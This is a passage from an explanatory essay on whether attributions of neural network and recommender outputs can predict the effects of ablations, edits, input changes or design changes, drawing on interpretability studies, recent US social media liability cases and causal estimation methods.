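Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, build the prediction into the definition. They treat a trained network as a collection of components, such as the filters of an image classifier (small sets of weights, each applied across the whole image). Let $f(z, C')$ be the network's output on input $z$ after someone ablates the set of components $C'$. A component attribution for $z$ gives each component $i$ a number $w_i$, and adds a constant $b$, so that

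$$f(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

The closer this sum comes to the real output for any set $C'$, the better the attribution. For item A in the factor model, the equation holds exactly, with $b = 0$ and contributions of 6 and 1. Shah and colleagues concede that there is no obvious reason for a plain sum to work in a network whose components interact.

Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), finds the numbers for one input as follows:

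1. Pick 5% or 10% of the components at random, set their weights to zero and record the output.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the list of components left on.

The output they record is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label, so it is positive when the network gets the image right. They applied COAR to three image classifiers:

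| Network | Training images | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer for images | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

To test the attributions, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of components and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. On ResNet-50, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. The best of four rival methods, leave-one-out, reached 0.34. It scores each component by the effect of ablating that component alone. COAR also beat all four rivals on the other two networks. On ResNet-18, its correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated, and fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Shah and colleagues report that COAR's attributions are also predictive for two language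 models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

A correlation of 0.65 means COAR's predictions account for about 42% of the variation in ResNet-50's output between ablations, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. So the effects of ablating filters partly add up, although most of the variation remains unexplained. The comparison favours COAR somewhat, since it learned from ablations of the same kind and size as those in the test. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing each filter alone, but together these effects only weakly predict what happens when about 1,100 filters are removed at once.

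Setting a component's weights to zero also doesn't remove it from the network. As Shah and colleagues point out, the later layers then receive signals unlike those in training, and the attribution predicts how the network responds to this disturbance. COAR also worked when they scaled down the components' activity instead of zeroing the weights.

### Choosing components to switch off

If the attributions predict the effects of ablations, an engineer should be able to use them to choose an ablation that has a wanted effect. Shah and colleagues' editing method starts with a few target inputs, on which the output should change, and some reference inputs, on which it shouldn't. For every component, it compares the average score on the two groups using a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error). It then ablates the components with the most extreme values, without any further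 training. They tried this on five tasks, one of them with two datasets:

| Task | Components ablated | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photograph of a ballpoint pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 | Correct label | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group, bird photographs | 210 | Accuracy rose from 64% to 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
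| Help the worst-served group, celebrity photographs | 26 | Accuracy rose from 47% to 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 | Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 37% to 84% | Change of at most 1% |
| Resist misleading words added to an image | 300 | Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% | No loss on images without added words |

The trigger was a blue square the researchers had added to half of the airplane pictures in the training data, which made the network likely to misclassify other pictures containing the square. The edit against misleading words used computer-generated examples, but it also raised accuracy on images with real written labels from 54% to 86%. When the researchers repeated the first task for every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set, one at a time, they could correct all of them, with a median drop in accuracy of no more than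 0.2%.

This is the best evidence that attributions can guide changes to a model. The edits worked on images that weren't used to choose them, and they needed few examples (20 from each group for the bird and celebrity photographs, ten pairs for the trigger). But every edit was an ablation, the kind of change the regression was fitted to predict. A company could try this on a recommender, with dieting videos as the target and other videos as the reference. If it worked as well as on images, the company would learn which components to switch off to lower the dieting videos' scores, but not how to retrain the model or what else to put in those components' place.

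### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

Engineers who correct a language model usually want to replace something rather than switch it off. For example, they may want the model to give a different answer to a factual question. It seems natural to find where the model stores the old answer and edit that part. Causal tracing, a common way of looking for the place, works like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the values inside the network. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
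2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the model's representation of "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded values at a few neighbouring layers. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect of those layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers with large tracing effects are the best to edit. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They did this at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

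Edits at a layer were generally no more successful for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing the true answer or strengthening it. Success varied more in some of these tests, but the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It was most useful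 when the task closely copied causal tracing by training the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in other layers, so a fact can be changed somewhere other than where it is stored. On their account, causal tracing is sound, but it answers a different question from which layer to edit. In terms of the four-part specification, tracing restores internal values on a noisy prompt and holds the weights fixed, while editing changes the weights and keeps the prompt as it is.

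Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes an exploration tool that traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. This example covers one fact and three wordings, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, taking a successful edit as proof that they found the right component. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter language model. It followed an earlier study that picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words. Simple classifiers could best tell true answers from false ones by reading these heads. Adding a fixed adjustment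 to the 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect.

But this adjustment came from the same measurements used to select the heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, though the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Both came close to the result of training with no restriction on which heads to edit. They then drew 24 single heads at random, and five of them were as effective on their own. Being able to fix a behaviour by editing a component is therefore little evidence that the component produced it. This objection is weaker against Shah and colleagues' edits, which are ablations, because an ablation can only disrupt what is already in a component, whereas a trained edit can add new information.

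In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the best defence of localisation. They agree that picking components by their effect on the output often works no better than updating the whole model. They explain that the components with the largest effects may extract an answer and pass it on, rather than look it up. Changing those components leaves the fact in the model, so a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

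To find where the models look up which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the network's internal values, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They edited only those layers in three language models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. These edits held up better than the alternatives when the researchers asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the models on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. The gain depended on understanding the mechanism, which required different manual analyses for different kinds of fact.

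In all this work, researchers don't know where a trained model really stores anything. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for making a model forget such details seemed to succeed when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the right location, even a simple method erased the details and resisted those attacks.

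Knowing the right location can therefore help a lot, at least when the information sits in a separate set of weights. Facts learned in ordinary training may be far less neatly arranged. Boglioni and colleagues explain that they couldn't use an attribution method to supply the true locations because such a test would measure only whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

### Networks that repair themselves

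Ablation has a further complication, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, examined in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that answer's score, with the outputs of all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. (They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, which is less of a disturbance than zeros.)

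For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But after the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. When they ablated layer 18, for example, layer 20 made up part of the loss. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a middle layer that adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

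Researchers had suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that training sometimes accidentally breaks parts of a network and therefore favors having backups, but they haven't tested this.

Self-repair makes it harder to decide which component is responsible for an output, as in the earlier case where a video reaches the user by two routes and closing either one alone makes no difference. The direct effect is the right measure of what a layer did in the intact model, while the total effect is the right measure of what ablating it would achieve. A small total effect doesn't show that the layer played no part, because the layers with the largest direct effects may also be the ones that other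 layers compensate for best.

Suppose two components back each other up, so that the output is 1 if either is working and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, because removing either one leaves the other working. A regression like COAR's, fitted to data in which each component is off 10% of the time, gives each a score of 0.1 and sets the constant $b$ to 0.81. It predicts 1.01 when both are on and 0.91 when one is off, both close to the real output of 1. When both are off, it predicts 0.81, but the real output is 0. If each component is off half the time in the data, the scores rise to 0.5 and the constant, which is also the prediction for both being off, falls to 0.25. The attribution therefore depends on how many components the engineer ablates while fitting it. This may be one reason why COAR's correlations fall when the test ablates more components than the fitting did.

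### When contributions can't predict the effect of a changed input

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if the input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. Two popular methods divide an output among the input's features. SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It considers adding the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each feature joins. Integrated gradients is a form of path integration that adds up the output's response to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, to the real input $x$:

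$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Both methods are complete, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline output. SHAP's baseline is an average over many inputs. Both methods are also linear, so if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method with both properties can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in a feature.

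Suppose a video's score depends only on how many dieting videos the user has finished, and this user has finished four. In one model, each finished video adds half a point, for a score of 2. In another, the first two videos add 1.5 points each and every later one subtracts half a point, which also gives 2. Relative to a baseline user who has finished none and scores 0, any attribution method that satisfies completeness gives the four videos a total contribution of 2 in both models. But a fifth video would raise the score to 2.5 in the first model and lower it to 1.5 in the second, so the contribution alone doesn't determine which way the score would move.

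The theorem generalises this example. Take two hypotheses about how the output varies with one feature near its present value, and any rule for choosing between them that uses only the attribution. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of accepting the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of rejecting the first hypothesis among all models for which the second is true. Then

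$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, does as well as this limit allows.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its present one, and that the baseline includes values outside the range we are asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any way we like near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. We can then adjust a model far from the input until the attribution takes any value we choose, without changing its behaviour near the input. Neural networks of moderate size are such a class, but linear models aren't, and their attributions do reveal their behaviour. A factor model's score is linear in the user's entries when the item's vector is fixed, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt predictions about changing one of those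 entries.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might predict better on networks trained on real data than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient there, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

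The proposed remedy is to run the model on many changed inputs and compare the outputs, which takes a lot of computation for one answer. In one example, with a cap on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on any of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to COAR, which attributes outputs to components rather than input features. COAR is also more like the remedy than like SHAP, because before assigning scores it makes many thousands of changes of the kind it has to predict.

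### Which changes an attribution predicts

The favourable and unfavourable results make sense together if an attribution predicts only changes similar to the one used to compute it. COAR's scores come from ablating random sets of components, and they predict further ablations of about the same size fairly well. Direct effects predict what happens if everything else stays fixed, which self-repair prevents in practice. Causal tracing identifies the internal values that would restore an answer, but it hardly helps in choosing where to write a new answer. To learn the effect of any other change to a trained model, an engineer has to make the change and run the model, but can use the attribution to decide what to try first.

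Retraining changes a model more than any of the experiments with COAR, causal tracing or self-repair did, since they all started from one trained network and left most of its weights alone. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a ranking of features would survive retraining. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. For example, people who finish dieting videos probably also follow dieting accounts, so two equally accurate models could each rely on a different one of these signals. A ranking that stays the same for both models is then either wrong about one of them or leaves the two signals unranked.

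The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. It assumes that equally good models disagree about which feature matters more. That is plausible for recommenders, since Gabbolini and colleagues found that factor models are unstable from one training run to the next.

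## Why attribution does not identify the design change that prevents a harm

An engineer can have a complete and accurate attribution of A's score and still not know what the company should have built instead. A more accurate attribution method wouldn't help. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An engineer computes an attribution from the deployed model and one fixed way of varying it, such as setting latent factors to zero.
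2. To claim that another design would have prevented a harm is to claim something about what would have happened to people under that design.
3. Two situations can share the same deployed model, and therefore every attribution, even though people in them would respond differently to the new design.

An attribution can't determine which design prevents the harm. Write $M$ for the deployed model, $r$ for the way people respond to what the system shows them, and $h(d, r)$ for the harm that occurs under design $d$. An attribution is a function $a(M)$. If responses $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both compatible with $M$, but $h(d, r_1)$ and $h(d, r_2)$ differ, then any rule that predicts the harm under $d$ from $a(M)$ alone must give the same prediction for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

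Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about changed inputs uses a similar argument, based on pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave differently. Here the model is the same in both situations, so even inspecting all of it would not help anyone tell them apart.

### Two users with the same vector

One example is enough to establish the third premise. Dana and Eli both have the vector (2, 1) and the same viewing history, and the system shows both of them A. The company then stops recommending A and B, but people can still find them by searching. C now ranks first for both users. Dana watches C, but Eli notices that the dieting videos are gone, searches for A and watches it.

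| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| First factor's contribution to A | 6 | 6 |
| Shown under the old design | A | A |
| Shown under the new design | C | C |
| Watches under the new design | C | A, through search |

The design change prevents the harm to Dana but not to Eli. Yet their attributions to latent factors, attributions to past actions, and counterfactual explanations are identical, because all three depend only on the model and the history.

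The two people have the same vector, even though they would behave very differently if the dieting videos were removed, because the model learned their vectors while the service was showing those videos to both of them. Neither had any reason to search for one, so the records don't show the difference between them. A longer history from the same period wouldn't reveal it either. Records from a week without dieting videos in the feed might, but they would add evidence the attribution lacks about how people respond.

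The same applies to whole services. Even if two services run identical models, the change would prevent most of the harm on one where nine in ten of the users at risk are like Dana, and very little on one where nine in ten are like Eli. Similarly, Tech Policy Press argues that publishing a platform's ranking code explains little without detailed data on user behaviour. For example, a high weight on one type of content doesn't mean that people will see a lot of it, since that also depends on how much of it other users produce.

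A company can get some of the missing evidence by adding a little noise to its rankings and recording how people react. In *Show me the algorithm*, Stray considers this method very promising because the same records let the company evaluate many alternative ranking policies, but he warns that the method can't reveal effects such as virality or changes in user behaviour. Eli's decision to start searching is a change in user behaviour, and an occasional missing dieting video might not be enough to prompt it.

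### Replacement items

If the company had banned only A, even Dana would have been no better off, because B would have taken its place. Removing an item prevents the harm it does minus the harm its replacement does. If A and B are equally harmful, that difference is zero. Demoting A wouldn't help either, because B would still score higher than C.

To know which removal would help, an engineer therefore needs the rest of the ranked list and a record of which items on it are harmful, and the attribution of A's score includes neither.

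The effect of the replacement item is easier to overlook in a feed that shows several items at once. If the system shows ten videos and the company removes one, the other nine stay and the eleventh-ranked video takes its place. Whether the removal helps depends on that video, which the user had not seen and so had no reason to ask about.

The problem is worse when the company has many dieting videos. If a hundred of them scored between 5 and 7, the company would have to remove them all before C ranked first. If it handled complaints one video at a time, it could resolve each complaint correctly and still show this user dieting videos for months.

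### A term that the old model did not have

The company could instead change how it ranks videos. A week after people watch a video, it asks some of them whether they regret it, and it trains a second model to predict the answer for every user and video. It then subtracts the predicted regret from the old score. For the user in the example, the result might be:

| Item | Old score | Predicted regret | New score |
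|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The system now shows C. The new term also deals with the replacement problem, because it lowers B's score as well as A's, and would lower the score of any new dieting video that people were likely to regret.

The result also depends on the size of the regret term. If the company subtracts predicted regret multiplied by a weight $w$, the scores of A, B and C are $7 - 3w$, $6.5 - 2w$ and 5. A ranks first when $w$ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and C when it is above 0.75. A cautious company that tried a weight of 0.6 would replace one dieting video with another, and might conclude that asking about regret was useless.

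An attribution of the old model could not have identified this term, because regret was not part of A's old score. Treating regret as a term with a weight of zero doesn't help, because everything else the company left out, such as the video's accuracy or the time of day, would also contribute zero points. The attribution would give no reason to add regret rather than one of the others.

The idea for a design change has to come from a source other than attribution. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list about 30 values that a recommender might serve, including mental health, privacy and civic engagement, and suggest measures and design changes for each. They compiled the list from earlier collections of values and a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society. The open problems they name include working out what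 effects recommenders cause and "non-behavioral algorithmic feedback", which would include asking people about regret.

Predicted regret could also fail, because someone in the middle of an eating disorder may not regret watching a dieting video, and the new term would then leave A's rank unchanged. The new scores in the table show only that the system would display C.

### What retraining does to the vectors

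The vectors stay the same if the company subtracts regret after the model has computed its scores, but they change if the company instead trains the model to predict how glad people were to have watched something.

Suppose the user later rates A at 1, B at 2 and C at 5 on a five-point scale of gladness. If we hold the items' vectors fixed for now and refit the user's vector to these ratings by least squares without a penalty, it moves from (2, 1) to about (−0.04, 1.26). The scores become 1.2 for A, 1.8 for B and 5.0 for C. The first factor, which contributed 6 points to A, now contributes about −0.1. An engineer could not have predicted this from the old vectors, because it depends on answers the company had never collected.

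Training then adjusts the items' vectors to everyone's answers, so the scores also change for users who gave no answers. If enough viewers regret A, training might move its vector from (3, 1) to (1, 1). For a user with the vector (1, 2), A's score would fall from 5 to 3. The users' vectors then adjust to the new item vectors, and so on until training converges. By then the first factor may no longer relate to dieting videos. This can happen even between runs with the same objective.

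The training data also changes once the new system is running. A service that shows C collects reactions to C and uses them the next time it trains the model. If searches count as evidence of interest, Dana's history will fill with videos like C and Eli's with videos like A, so their vectors will move apart. The model a year later therefore depends partly on how people responded to the new design, which no one could have learned from the old model.

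### Objections to the argument

In practice, many engineers use attribution to find faults. For example, an attribution to past actions might show that most of A's score came from a night when videos kept playing while the user slept. An engineer could then try giving less weight to videos that started automatically, a change they might not have thought of otherwise. The attribution doesn't establish that this change would have prevented the harm, but it makes the change worth testing before others. However, attribution directs attention to parts the model already has, so an engineer who tests only changes based on attributions will never try adding predicted regret.

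Pairs like Dana and Eli may be rare, since collaborative filtering works only if people with similar vectors usually behave alike. But its success shows that similar people react similarly to the items on offer, which is much weaker evidence that they will do the same thing when those items disappear. A company may know from past changes that few people search for what the feed stops showing. It can then predict the effect of a ban quite well, but only because of what it knows about searching.

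The second premise has an exception when the harm is the display itself. Suppose a court has ordered the service not to show A to anyone because someone filmed it secretly. We then don't need to predict what viewers will do next. If the proposed change is also an ablation, no further calculation is needed. For example, setting the first factor to zero puts C first for this user instead of A.

Even here, ablation may be a poor design choice. Suppose we add a harmless cookery video, D, with the vector (2.2, 1.5), which scores 5.9. If nobody regrets watching D, subtracting predicted regret puts it first, ahead of C's 5. Ablating the first factor cuts D's score to 1.5 and leaves C on top with 4. Both changes keep the dieting videos away from the user, but the ablation also removes the harmless video that the user was most likely to enjoy. We can calculate these effects from the vectors and the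 predicted regret, but not from the contributions to A's score alone.

Research on fairness provides a more substantial exception of the same kind. In *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation*, Ge, Tan and colleagues (2022) want explanations to guide the design of recommenders. They study systems that give popular products far more exposure than others, and ask which product features, such as screen size or battery, contribute to the disparity. For each feature, they look for the smallest change to the model's inputs that would bring exposure to a chosen level of fairness. They then rank the features by how well the change trades fairness against recommendation quality. They report that using the top-ranked features gives a better trade-off than any method they compared it with.

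The explanation from Ge and colleagues helps to choose a change, but it doesn't conflict with the argument. Exposure is a property of the lists that the system produces, so they can calculate it without knowing how anyone will react. Their method also searches for changes that reach a stated goal, which an ordinary attribution doesn't do. The lists can't show whether a change would make buyers or sellers better off.

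One objection to the first premise is that an engineer could attribute a recommendation to terms of the training objective instead of parts of the trained model. The engineer would train the model with and without each term, measure how the results differ, and divide the difference among the terms, perhaps by Shapley values. Three terms give eight combinations to train, but 15 terms, the number of reactions that X's newer model predicts, give 32,768, so in practice the engineer would have to sample them.

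This would work, and the result could reasonably be called an attribution. But the engineer would have built the alternative designs and compared them, which is what answering the design question requires. The method also divides credit only among the terms someone thought to include. And if the engineer measures what the models recommend and not what happens to users, the method can't distinguish a service whose users are like Dana from one whose users are like Eli.

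### Design counterfactuals have limits too

A design counterfactual is useful only if it describes the alternative design precisely enough that someone could build it. Asking whether some different design would have prevented the harm tells us little, because the answer is nearly always yes. For example, a service without videos would not have shown A. "Subtract predicted regret with a weight of 1" is much closer to a buildable design than "Don't recommend harmful videos", which is not yet a design because it doesn't specify how the system should recognise harmful videos.

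People outside a company rarely know which alternatives it had. At a workshop Stray describes, a platform employee suggested that the most useful transparency would be something like court proceedings, documenting what the company was looking at when it made its decisions. Such a record could show that engineers proposed a regret term and someone rejected it. Stray expects that companies would respond by making some decisions outside the recorded proceedings.

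A design change can also reduce harm on average without preventing it for a particular person. In a hypothetical experiment on a large group of users recovering from eating disorders, 30 in every 100 relapse under the old design and 18 in every 100 under the new one. The new design therefore prevents 12 relapses per 100 users overall. One woman who relapsed under the old design wants to know whether she would have avoided relapse under the new one.

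If the new design never causes a relapse that the old one would have avoided, it would have spared 12 of the 30 people who relapsed, so her chance of being among them is 40%. If it would instead have spared all 30 but caused relapses in 18 other people, who searched for dieting videos and found more harmful ones, her chance is 100%. The experiment can't show which of these cases, or anything in between, is true, because nobody lives through the same months under both designs. More participants would make the estimates of 30 and 18 more precise, but the range would still run from 40% to 100%.

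Assuming that the new design harms nobody is more reassuring, but it weakens her own case. To narrow the range, she would need evidence about herself, such as what she did during a month when she was shown no dieting videos.

Finally, a company can know that a change works without knowing why. If relapses fall after the company adds a regret term, the cause might be better videos, or a duller feed that people spend less time on. The cause makes no difference to the people in the experiment, but if the benefit comes from boredom, it may vanish as soon as the company finds harmless videos that keep people watching just as long. Attribution can help engineers form a hypothesis about why the change worked and whether it will keep working.

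### The alternative design test in American law

American courts have long had to decide whether a manufacturer should have used a different design. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. California's risk-benefit test is similar. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes it as weighing the benefits of the challenged design against its risks, taking into account the feasibility, cost and availability of a safer alternative.

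Such a test requires a stated alternative, which can be a part that the product never had. A plaintiff can argue that a saw should have had a guard without explaining how each part of the saw contributed to the cut. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP notes that adaptive software raises new questions for the test. It is harder to apply to a recommender, partly because one that is retrained every day has no single fixed design. A court would have to decide whether "the design" means the vectors on the day of the injury or the objective that produced them.

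Platforms sometimes introduce the alternative design themselves. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, argues that special accounts for teenagers don't establish liability but are concrete evidence that platforms can adopt safer designs without losing their core functions. The accounts are good evidence that an alternative was feasible, but not that it would have prevented harm to a particular teenager.

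The best-known recent case came close to applying the risk-benefit test but didn't. A woman identified as K.G.M. sued several companies in Los Angeles, claiming that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She sued for both product liability and negligence, but the court held that social media platforms are services, not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury. According to SCOCAblog, the court also rejected the test partly because everyone uses social media differently. SCOCAblog disagrees with that reasoning because the test concerns the design, whatever any one user experiences. That seems right for deciding whether a design is defective, but a court still has to decide whether the defect injured this plaintiff.

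In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. It also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

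A substantial-factor finding is less specific than a design counterfactual, since the jury didn't have to choose an alternative version of Instagram and decide how K.G.M. would have fared on it. But her claim that the companies should have warned users of the risks did involve a fairly specific alternative. Her expert said the warnings should be large and prominent. Google argued that she had no evidence that any warning would have prevented the harm. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) left this question to the jury, citing her mother's testimony that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known of the dangers earlier. A parent's testimony after the event is generally weak evidence, but unlike an average over thousands of users, it concerns the one person at issue.

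The case is also less relevant to items A, B and C than it first appears, because it concerned design features, and a complaint that the system chose A over C is hard to separate from the content of A. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content. In a June ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared".

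The federal court that handles many similar lawsuits allows a different set of claims from the Los Angeles court. In a rural Kentucky school district's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists eight alleged defects that can support a claim. Six are failures to provide something, such as effective parental controls, robust age checks or session limits that users can set themselves. Like the regret term, these features are missing from the existing system, so attributing its behaviour to its components would not reveal them. But the order rules out claims about endless feeds, which the Los Angeles court allowed, and about the "use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement". A plaintiff who blamed the missing regret term would probably have difficulty in that court.

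Law360's *Breathitt County Board of Education v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* records that the companies agreed to settle the school district's case in May 2026, before a trial due to start in June, so no jury decided it.

Settlements can impose design changes directly. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory for about $18 billion and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that part of the settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. Without similar limits on other services, a teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead, much as B takes over when the company bans A. The condition reduces this replacement problem, whatever the negotiators' reasons for including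 it.

A second trial in Los Angeles might have tested a claim closer to the example. An 18-year-old known as K.D.B. said that the design of Instagram and Facebook had caused her mental health problems and disordered eating. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), Meta settled with her at the end of October, two days after jury selection began. The trial was expected to go ahead against Snap, which makes Snapchat, but that jury will not have to decide whether a different design of Instagram would have prevented her harm.

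## How the effect of a design change is measured

To find out whether a new design would prevent a harm, a company has to compare what happens to people under that design with what happens to them under the old one. Statisticians write $Y_i(d)$ for what would happen to person $i$ under design $d$, and call it a potential outcome. The average effect of replacing design 0 with design 1 is

$$\Delta = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

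In the earlier relapse example, where $Y$ is 1 for someone who relapses and 0 for someone who doesn't, Δ is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual outcome" for what would have happened to each person under the other design. This outcome has to be estimated.

Counting what people do after a recommendation doesn't measure this effect, because some of them would have done the same thing anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat recommended and clicks on it. Without the recommendation, that person might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Earlier studies counted such clicks and credited recommenders with roughly 10% to 30% of site activity, which probably overstates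 the recommenders' effect. Similarly, a count of dieting videos watched through the feed would include views by people like Eli, who would have searched for them without it.

### Reweighting the old system's records

The method that takes the least work uses records the company already has. Suppose the old system chose at random, showing A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. In ten views it showed A eight times and C twice. Viewers regretted four of the views of A and neither of the views of C, so the regret rate was 0.4. The company wants to know the regret rate under a new system that would show A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8.

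Inverse propensity weighting answers this by counting each recorded view more heavily if the new system would have been likelier to produce it, and less heavily if it would have been less likely:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the item shown in view $i$, $x_i$ is the information the system had about the user, $y_i$ is 1 if the user regretted the view and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that a system shows that item to that user.

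| Item | Old probability | New probability | Weight of each view | Regretted views | Weighted regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted regrets add up to 1. Dividing this by the ten views gives an estimate of the new system's regret rate without anyone having to use it. The estimate is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the old system.

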